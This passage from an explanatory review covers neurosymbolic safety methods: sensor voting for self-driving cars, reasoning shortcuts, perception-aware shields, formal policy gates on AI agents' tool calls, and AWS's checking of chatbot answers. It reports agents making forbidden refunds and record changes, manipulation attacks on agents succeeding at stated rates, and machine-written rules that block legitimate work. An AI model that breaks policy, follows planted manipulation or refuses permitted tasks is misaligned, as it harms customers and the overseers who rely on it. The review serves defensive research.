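Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize this problem and set a target for it. They put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving and want dangerous sensing errors to be a thousand times rarer, at one per billion hours. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. They propose three separate sensing systems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and raises a false alarm with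 probability at most *p*, then the majority makes one of these errors with probability at most

6 × c × p²

The number c measures how strongly the systems' errors coincide, and equals 1 if they are independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. The developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

The saving depends on c. If two of the systems always missed the same dangers, the majority would miss them too, about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because radar works in bad weather, and fog tends to make cameras miss objects but makes lidar detect objects that aren't there. These reasons are sensible, but they don't provide a measured value for c.

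### How a network can learn the wrong symbols

More training might correct an isolated mistake such as a misjudged speed. Reasoning shortcuts are harder to remove because the network can get a perfect training score with the wrong symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a car that represents pedestrians as red lights. The car's training data show only whether it should stop or go, and a formal rule connects the network's symbols to that decision.

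They derived a formula for the number of symbol assignments that fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network trains on all four possible situations: neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, and both. The network must classify "neither" correctly, because only that combination leads to "go". For each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. More data of the same kind would not eliminate any of the shortcuts.

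*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. "Red light or pedestrian" means the same if the two terms are swapped, so the network cannot learn from the rule which is which. Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network receives three images of digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image as zero.

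Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur with three common kinds of hybrid. One, DeepProbLog, enforces the rules through an output layer, and the other two use training penalties. In one task, the systems learned from pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The training data included every possible pair. Among runs with nearly perfect training scores, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of hybrid.

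A harder version included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses things or reports things that aren't there. A hybrid trained with a semantic loss, the penalty described earlier, scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on identifying the digits.

The team also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with labels for four actions and 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. DeepProbLog guaranteed that the predictions obeyed the traffic rules. But when it learned only from the correct actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts, so it often applied the rules to concepts it had identified incorrectly.

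### Remedies and their labeling costs

The remedies that Marconato and colleagues tested differ greatly in what engineers have to provide. The driving results in this table are for DeepProbLog.

| Remedy | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Determine each concept separately | No extra labels, but a suitable network design | Removed all shortcuts on digit sums when training covered every pair; failed with 16 of the 100 pairs |
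| Train on a second task that uses the same concepts | Correct answers for the second task | Raised DeepProbLog's digit score to 99.8 for sums and products together, from 0 for sums alone and 38 for products alone |
| Penalize the network if its symbols are not enough to reconstruct the image | No extra labels | No improvement by itself with the 16 pairs |
| Encourage the network to use all its concepts equally often | No extra labels | Raised the concept score on driving scenes from 39.4 to 48.1 |
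| Label the concepts directly | Up to 21 labels for each driving scene | Raised the concept score on driving scenes from 39.4 to 60.5, but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2 |

In the traffic example, the simple remedies can fail if the training data omit a situation. If the network determines "red light" and "pedestrian" separately and trains on all four situations, only the correct one of the 27 assignments fits. But if the data never include a pedestrian at a green light, a second assignment also fits, in which the network never outputs "pedestrian". The car would then pass every test drawn from the same data but fail to stop for someone crossing on green.

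A second task can help even without concept labels. Suppose the same network also learns to drive an ambulance that may ignore red lights but must stop for pedestrians. Only 4 of the 27 assignments fit both tasks, and the network identifies pedestrians correctly under all 4. This approach requires a set of tasks that separates the concepts, which engineers may not have.

Direct labels are the most dependable remedy for driving scenes, but even with them the concept score was only about 60. The system with the better symbols had the lower action score, so a developer who compared the two only on driving decisions would pick the one with worse grounding.

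Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), BDD-OIA marks pedestrians as present only if they caused the car to stop, so a network that detected every visible pedestrian would lose points. Some scenes also carry both "move forward" and "stop" as the correct action. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), a stopping rule written with six simplified concepts agreed with the dataset's labels 97.1% of the time. The researchers left out the expert knowledge they had hoped to add for the full set of 21 concepts because the labels did not support it.

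The same paper tested whether such expert knowledge could replace concept labels on the digit task. Expert knowledge alone achieved a concept score of about 50 out of 100 at best, and training that gave even modest weight to concept labels scored far higher. Large pretrained models have not made labels unnecessary. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a model trained on both images and text had a concept accuracy of 0% on simulated driving scenes. Further training on concept labels raised this to 37% on familiar kinds of scenes and 32% on unfamiliar ones.

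Shortcuts also affect security. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared hybrids with a plain neural network on Pathfinder, a task that involves tracing paths between dots in an image. Both kinds of system were right about 73% of the time. But when the researchers made tiny changes to the images, designed to cause errors, the hybrids lost 97% to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 71% for the plain network. The hybrids had learned to signal their answer by switching a single dot on or off, regardless of where the real dots were.

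The researchers discovered this by plotting the hybrids' symbols over the images, which they could not have done with the plain network. Hybrids also did much better on other tasks. When they had to count the threes and fours among five handwritten digits, the same kind of attack removed 7% to 9% of their accuracy, compared with 31% for a plain network that was initially about as accurate. A symbolic component can therefore make a system more robust when its symbols are well grounded, and engineers can inspect the symbols to check whether they are.

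### Shields that allow for errors in perception

A shield can take into account that perception will sometimes be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for a plane that uses a camera to follow the center line of a taxiway. The researchers divided the plane's possible positions and headings into 15 states and tested the design on a small simulated robot. The perception system returns a set of states that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set.

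Requiring greater certainty makes the sets of possible states larger. The plane then leaves the taxiway less often but gets stuck more often, which happens when no action is safe in every state in the set. At 95%, the plane sometimes completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that trusted the camera. At 99% and above, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the overall risk only for a plane with perfect perception. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the plane always has a permitted action, then the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

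1 − (1 − λ)^n

The strictest shield in the experiments used λ = 0.1. With that value, the formula guarantees only that the risk over 30 steps is at most 96%. The actual risk may be far lower, but guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0003.

The 99% figure is uncertain when perception is imperfect. It holds if the images in operation come from the same mix of situations as the calibration images, but a shield changes how the plane moves and therefore which situations it meets. Perception could be right 99% of the time on average and still be less accurate in the positions where a shielded plane spends most of its time. The team left a proof for this case to future work.

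In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address this by estimating the error rates separately for each true state, so the rates do not depend on how often the plane visits that state. They calculate a range for each rate from labeled images, and the shield uses these ranges to update its estimate of where the plane might be.

Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a plane that is on or off the center line. Suppose the shield starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the plane is on the line. The camera then reports "on the line". It gives this report 70% to 90% of the time when the plane is on the line and 20% to 40% of the time when it is not. In the worst case, the updated probability is

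(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

In the best case, it is 0.87. If an action is safe only on the line and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, the shield blocks it.

The method guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of labeled images, every permitted action meets the required level of safety for a limited number of steps. It assumes engineers know exactly how the plane responds to each command, the list of states is complete, and the true error rates in operation fall within the estimated ranges. Scarbro and Mangal tested it on four simulated problems and found it generally made the systems safer than earlier shields. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version that relies on sampling could handle them but lacks the guarantee.

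Narrow ranges also require a lot of labeled data. With 15 true states and 15 possible reports, there are 225 rates to estimate. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that all the ranges are right, and they have 1,000 images of one state in which a particular misreading never occurs. By Scarbro and Mangal's method, the true rate of that misreading could still be as high as 0.9%. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about 9 million images of that state.

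Even that many images would not help if conditions changed. If they were all taken on clear days, fog could push the error rates outside the estimated ranges, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The shield also covers only the states on its list, which are combinations of position and heading. None of them represents a fuel truck parked across the taxiway, so the shield could let the plane drive straight into it.

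## Agents whose tool calls are checked against written policies

Unlike a self-driving car, an AI agent that works on a company's database can look up many of the facts it needs, such as who placed an order and how they paid, so grounding is less of a problem. Its requirements are harder to formalize, though, because a refund policy is written in ordinary English for employees who can use their judgment, whereas following distance is largely a matter of physics.

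These agents run on a general language model, which talks to the customer and chooses what to do next. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, such as one to refund a certain order to a certain card. Developers usually put the company's policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Some also add a gate, a separate program that intercepts every tool call and allows or denies it by formal rules. A gate is a kind of shield, and its rules apply regardless of how the model arrived at the call.

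### One refund, step by step

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) introduced such a gate in *LEANGUARD*, with rules written as Lean programs. Suppose an online shopper wants to return a pair of shoes and get the refund on a new credit card. The model proposes a tool call that names the order, the shoes and the new card.

1. The software that runs the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's systems.
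2. A program called an adapter reads the shop's database and extracts the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order, whether it has arrived and how the customer paid. Nothing that the model or a retrieved document asserts counts as a fact.
3. LeanGuard checks the rules. The customer must have proved their identity and must own the order. The agent must have looked up the order's status earlier. The shoes must have arrived, the customer must have confirmed this exact return, and the refund must go to a payment method that the policy permits.
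4. The new card breaks the payment rule, and the customer has not yet confirmed anything. LeanGuard denies the call and returns the names of the failed rules with a hint in plain English.
5. The model proposes a refund to the original card instead, and the customer confirms it on a separate screen. This confirmation covers only this call and works only once.
6. LeanGuard allows the call. It records the decision before the refund runs, so that a retry cannot issue a second refund while the outcome of the first is unknown.

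The general formula for the decision is

allow = (some permit covers the call) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check runs into an error)

The last condition guards against missing data. If a rule requires that an order has not already been refunded and the record is missing, LeanGuard denies the call, whereas a carelessly written program might treat the order as eligible.

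Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision matches a separate mathematical definition of the rules for every possible history of events. Lean's kernel checked the proof. The guarantee assumes that the adapter's reports of the database are accurate and that every consequential call passes through the gate. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state the same two conditions for their gate, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They add that translating a policy from prose into rules carries no formal guarantee.

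FORGE also keeps a graph of the messages, documents and results that may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email may depend on both a confidential file and a document from an untrusted source. FORGE's rules use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false. This can make the rules stricter or looser. If a rule requires an approval and the records contain none, FORGE blocks the action. But if nobody has labeled a file as confidential, FORGE treats it as not confidential and lets the email go out.

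### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Researchers often test such agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Each business has a written policy and a database, and a language model plays the customer. The agent solves a task if it passes an automatic check, mostly of the database's final state.

Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft rules from the three policies and then corrected the drafts by hand, ending up with 45 rules for 43 tools. They ran each of five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks.

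| | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed records | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversations that a judge model flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules allow.

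The drop in solved tasks was statistically significant when the gate only refused calls, but not when it also gave a reason. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents were less likely to repeat a refused call. Even with explanations, success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while it rose slightly for the airline and the telephone company. Two of the 45 rules were stricter than the written policies, and 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls broke only those two, which may explain part of the loss.

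The researchers also tested whether Lean could correct a refused call by itself. A search program looked for a similar call and proved that the rules allowed it. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. In 64 of these cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method, as in the shoe example. The search ran only after the conversations had ended, so no agent used its corrections. The customer also might not want the permitted refund, and may prefer to keep the shoes if the money cannot go to a new card.

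### Why the judge still flagged conversations

The judge was the largest Qwen model, which looked for calls that broke the full written policy, including parts that the Lean rules omit. A flag can therefore mean that the rules have a gap or that the judge made a mistake. LeanGuard had allowed all 182 of the calls that the judge flagged in the two gated conditions. Sankar and colleagues sorted them by reason:

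| What the judge objected to | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, though LeanGuard had a matching confirmation on record | 71 |
| A decision based on records that the judge could not see | 37 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
| Transfers to a human employee | 23 |
| Missing consent for actions that need no confirmation under the Lean rules | 18 |
| Other behavior without a Lean rule | 5 |
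| Calls that only read data | 5 |

The 37 objections about unseen records are probably mistakes. In 18 of these cases, LeanGuard had allowed the agent to turn on roaming because the records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. The objections about the order of requests also seem mistaken, since the written policies don't regulate it. The objections about transfers point to a real gap, because the written policy restricts transfers and the Lean rules do not.

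The 71 objections about consent are harder to interpret because, in these experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and decided whether the customer had agreed. That model was sometimes wrong, for example when it recorded an approval but left out the customer's spending limit. In such cases the judge was right, and LeanGuard applied a sound rule to a false record. Grounding is therefore still a problem for office agents wherever a fact exists only in conversation, though a real confirmation screen would remove much of this problem.

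Because the flags mix these causes, the 5.6% and 6.5% do not measure how much of the written policy the gate fails to enforce.

### When a language model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand takes skilled labor for every new policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examined what goes wrong when a language model writes them and a gate enforces them literally. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone, which look up customers by email address or by name and zip code. No conversation could have got past the first step. A rule for the airline would have required the customer's approval before the agent could even check a flight's status.

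NOMOS catches such defects without a language model, by comparing each rule with a list of the tools, the information each tool accepts, and the tools that can satisfy each condition. After this comparison, NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of the 53 for the shop (13%). Once it had merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the resulting 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call.

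A rule can pass these checks and still reverse the policy's meaning. The telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. During development, the model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had solved the task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

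Another error remained after the replay. The airline does not let passengers change basic economy flights, but it does let them upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both and would have refused at least four legitimate upgrades in the recorded conversations. The reference rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand to measure violations contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have refused, including the upgrades. Agreement between two formal versions of a policy is weak evidence that either states the policy correctly.

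The gate reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy, as measured by the reference rules, from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These starting rates are far higher than one would expect from LeanGuard's 33 calls, partly because that count leaves out the most common violation, acting without the customer's confirmation. The rates also depend on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

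Most of the remaining violations came from missing rules. In the shop, 21 of the 40 were breaches of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go. Without a rule for it, NOMOS would have let the shoe refund go to the new card if the customer had confirmed the return.

### How much of a hospital's policy a gate can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) asked how many requirements symbolic rules could enforce at all. They studied the airline policy from τ²-bench, the policy of an in-car voice assistant, and a policy for an assistant that reads and updates hospital records. The hospital benchmark had no safety policy, so language models generated one with 88 requirements. Hong and colleagues excluded statements that only gave information, that no agent's behavior could fulfill, or that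 made no sense with the available tools.

| Policy | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by symbolic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Hospital records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. For instance, the gate can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it.

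For the hospital, the researchers wrote rules covering 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark's software already enforced one more, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital could supply that knowledge, so rules could cover more than the 23 out of 88. Even if all 34 had rules, 40% of the requirements in scope would have none.

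In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried automatic translation on the same 88 requirements. A language model wrote rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. Cedar's tools checked the rules for errors and contradictions, and a second language model compared them with the original text. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of the hospital assistant. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 (56%) of 300 ordinary runs recorded under the 23 hand-coded rules, and 42 (86%) of 49 runs in which the user tried to make the agent break the policy.

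Mondl and colleagues attribute these blocks to broader coverage. The Cedar set contains rules that the hand-coded set lacked, but the block rate is a poor measure of what those rules add. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, and a gate that refused every change would have blocked all 86. The study did not measure whether the agent could still do useful work. About a third of the individual denials came from rules that a model had copied from the earlier team's software because the policy text did not contain them.

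Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rule, including those on how the assistant presents itself and how it discusses clinical reasoning. Some rules enforce a requirement only loosely. For example, the user must confirm that they have reviewed the patient's allergies before the agent orders a drug. The software checks for this confirmation by matching words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none" in the user's earlier messages, so a match does not show that anyone reviewed the allergies.

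All three policies in Hong's study concern agents with a fixed job. The team also reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, and 49 of them stated no requirements. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining the key term. Of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a specific job, 5 stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, but none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. These counts don't show whether researchers could write such rules, but the team also had trouble reconstructing rules from existing tests. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent was supposed to refuse a question as a breach of privacy in one task and answer a nearly identical question in another, so no single rule could satisfy both.

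### What strict gates cost

On τ²-bench, gates often reduce task success only slightly and sometimes raise it. With FORGE, three frontier models solved 81.5% of the airline tasks on average, up from 74.7%, and 87.4% of the shop tasks, up from 86.3%. Hong and colleagues found no loss of usefulness on any of their three benchmarks. They suggest that a refusal with an explanation lets the agent try a permitted alternative. Yu and colleagues add that a forbidden change to the airline's records usually fails the task anyway, so blocking it gives the agent another chance.

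Agents fail many more ordinary tasks when a gate permits only what someone has explicitly authorized. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on seven domains of DTap, a separate benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attempts to manipulate the agent. The agent had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. The most direct kind of attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and to zero in travel, finance and law.

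Telecom was the exception because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes to records. Success on them stayed at about 75%, while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the medical domain, LeanGuard blocked patient registration, which made almost every later step impossible and accounted for about half of all the lost tasks. A real company would give its agent permission to make some changes, so the overall figures probably exaggerate both the loss of ordinary tasks and the protection against attacks.

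Yu and colleagues found that how much the checks hinder an agent also depends on where the details of a task come from. They tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, which has four groups of tasks. The most important rule let the agent send, share or book something only if the user had named the recipient or other target. For bank transfers, the agent could also send money to anyone the user had paid before.

| Tasks | Ordinary tasks solved without the gate | With the gate |
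|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The differences for travel and banking could be due to chance. The other two are too large for that, and Yu and colleagues attribute them to how often legitimate tasks involve targets that the agent finds by reading. For instance, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the gate refuses a payment that the user wanted.

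Much of what people want from a general assistant is to find something out and then act on it, so a rule like this makes the agent less useful as tasks become more open. The rule did not become weaker, however. The gate disrupted ordinary work the most in the Slack tasks, where the agent lost most of its usefulness, but it also reduced successful attacks there from 70.5% to zero.

More detailed records can recover some of the performance that agents lose under these policies. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules that gave similar protection on AgentDojo. With neither set, the agent solved 83.7% of ordinary tasks. It solved 33.2% under a standard policy that restricts the flow of information, and 62.5% under rules that used FORGE's graph of what had influenced each action.

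### Duties, commands and replies outside the gate

Some duties are too vague for a rule. Hong and colleagues found four kinds among the requirements they judged unenforceable: keeping a certain tone, making no unsupported claims, following a set procedure, and using common sense. Engineers can sometimes make such a duty enforceable by replacing it with a precise one, but this changes what the agent is required to do. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A gate could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would then also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want money back for this delay".

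Other gaps come from the tools. A tool that cancels a ticket has one effect, which a rule can describe. But a command line can run any program, and by Rice's theorem no checker can predict the behavior of every program. LeanGuard denies any call whose effect it cannot determine. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, nearly half of them general shell commands. It also stopped 835 orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, because it could not determine a trade's effect without a stated price.

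Airlines and shops can avoid this problem by giving their agents only narrow tools, but general-purpose agents need broad tools to handle a wide range of tasks. Hong and colleagues class coding assistants such as Claude Code as general-purpose agents because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A gate can permit commands whose effects it can determine, but it must either refuse the rest or let them run with unknown effects.

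Finally, an agent can do harm without calling any tool. In DTap, 289 attacks succeeded even though LeanGuard allowed no changes to any record, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls at all. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, a false account of company policy or a misleading diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks that DTap scored only on the agent's reply, the success rate was 41.0% without LeanGuard and still 30.2% with it.

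## Chatbot answers checked against policy documents

A gate on tool calls cannot stop an agent from telling a customer something false about the company's policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service for this problem called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a formal version of the policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at AWS, describe and test the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

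### From a policy document to a verdict

The company translates its policy once, before launching the chatbot. A language model splits the document into passages and turns each one into variables and logical rules. Software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and checks for contradictory rules. Employees can then read the rules as "if … then …" sentences, correct them and try them on sample questions, though this review is optional.

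Each answer needs its own translation. Three language models separately turn the customer's question and the chatbot's reply into premises, such as "the visitor is a senior", and a conclusion, such as "the visitor can enter". If the translations disagree, the service by default reports that the text is ambiguous. If they agree, a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, returns one of four verdicts:

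- Valid: the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy's rules.
- Invalid: the conclusion contradicts them.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts that the exchange leaves out.
- Impossible: the premises already contradict the rules.

Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may cover up to half the total fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit, but the discount then drops to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The visit costs $35.75 including tax without credits, but $35.34 with $15 of credits. In the second case the total fee is $38.13, and the senior spends $9 on the credits and $23.13 in cash, plus tax. The solver finds this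 case and returns "Satisfiable". Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the same answer and accepted it.

The solver's verdict depends on how "final expense" is translated into formal rules. The rules apply the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If the park taxes the whole admission fee instead, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The solver cannot determine which the park meant.

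The rules constrain answers only if something checks the answers against them. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used the same service to generate accounting rules but put them in the instructions of an agent that answers financial questions. The rules raised the agent's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%, but nothing blocked answers that broke them.

### Why a sentence is harder to check than a tool call

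A tool call has separate fields for the order, the item and the card, so LeanGuard can apply its rules directly. A reply such as "you should be fine with the new card" has no fields, so a language model first has to translate it into claims that can be checked. The check therefore relies on a neural network, and its guarantee depends on how accurately that network translates. Unlike a bad suggestion from AlphaGeometry's network, which wastes computing time, a bad translation can get a false answer approved.

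The solver also accepts the customer's premises without checking them. If a 50-year-old claims to be a senior, "Valid" means only that a senior would get the discount. LeanGuard would look up such a fact in the company's records.

An overly strict rule makes a gate block legitimate actions, but an answer checker uses rules as premises, so a rule broader than the policy lets the solver prove answers that the policy does not support. Suppose an airline refunds passengers for long delays only if they did not travel. If the translated rule omits that condition, the checker will confirm refunds that the airline does not owe.

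### What 99% soundness means

Bayless and colleagues tested the service on questions about policy documents with answers that people had annotated. They kept 349 valid answers and assembled 173 that were not valid, mostly by removing a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. Three runs over these 522 answers gave 1,566 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the formal rules. They define soundness as

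soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The service approved an answer 176 times, and 13 of those approvals, about 1 in 14, were wrong. Its soundness was 99.2%, calculated as 1 − 13/1,566, where the denominator counts all decisions, including the many in which the service approved nothing. To reach this figure, the service left 884 of the 1,047 decisions on valid answers (84%) unconfirmed.

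A checker can gain soundness by abstaining. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 860 | 20 | 98% | 97.7% |
| Cautious | 90 | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |

The cautious checker has the higher soundness, although its approvals are wrong about four times as often as the generous checker's. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker that approved everything would have 99.5% soundness.

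The experiment shows a similar pattern. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, raised the service's soundness from 98.6% to 99.2% but cut the share of valid answers it confirmed from 31.7% to 15.6%. Soundness rose because the service approved fewer answers; the share of approvals that were correct fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%.

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, but their system left 962 of 1,131 decisions on valid answers unconfirmed. This time, requiring agreement raised the share of approvals that were correct from 92.2% to 94.4%. Three language-model judges that had to agree, with no solver, reached 92.4% and confirmed more than twice as many valid answers. An and colleagues concede that their soundness measure "rewards abstention" and report the share of valid answers confirmed alongside it. Another hybrid,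 LINC, had the highest soundness, at 99.9%, but confirmed only 6.6% of valid answers.

They defend the measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. The chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass the customer to an employee. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the solver's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

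Repeated revision could also produce wrong answers that happen to pass the check. One small test suggests that this service is less prone to the problem than other checkers. On 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the service approved 1 reply after up to ten rounds of revision, while four rival methods approved 9 to 14. An and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbots may make subtler errors than the mechanically altered answers in the main test.

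### What human review adds

Bayless and colleagues also had people correct the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that they were eligible for a refund, the service returned "Impossible".

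Several hours of work on such problems raised the number of valid answers confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. With only 18 cases, zero wrong approvals would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, even if every case had been new to the reviewers. However, they had already used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

Longer documents are much harder to review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Formalizing a text can at least reveal faults in its wording, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found with 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines. At Ryanair, the reviewers could not tell whether a passenger who traveled after a five-hour delay was entitled to a refund, which only someone with authority over the policy could decide.

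### Translation errors that a solver cannot see

A wrong translation of the policy can still give the right verdict on some questions. The park's policy defines seniors as people older than 65. If the formal rule is "65 or older", the service will be right about a 70-year-old but wrong about someone who is exactly 65.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. Of the 950 formal translations of written problems in their test set, 260 ran successfully and produced the same verdict as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it. They measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen equivalent translation above a randomly chosen faulty one. The solver's verdict alone scored 50%, the same as guessing, because these errors leave the verdict unchanged. A language model trained to spot them scored 96%.

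The trained model had learned to match the reference, which may be wrong about what the text means. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models what each text meant in a set of disputed cases. Against the panel's majority view, the trained model scored 68%, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 78%.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a repair method that needs no reference translation. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then compares the two formal versions. If they differ, a language model looks for the first faulty step and corrects it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate language model estimated that the meaning of rules that still failed the comparison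 after repair had changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of rules that passed.

The comparison can miss an error in the first translation. If "older than 65" becomes "65 or older" in logic, accurate translations back into English and then into logic again preserve the mistake, so the two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. When Singh and colleagues tested a round-trip check on 488 translations, it scored 58%, not much better than guessing.

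Other systems add a direct comparison with the source. *SatIR* (2026) describes a tool that matches patients to clinical trials. After the solver accepts a formula, a second check looks for mistakes such as a reversed condition or a missing qualifier. The tool may weaken or skip a requirement that remains too hard to formalize, but it records this, so a doctor can see which requirements the solver never fully checked.

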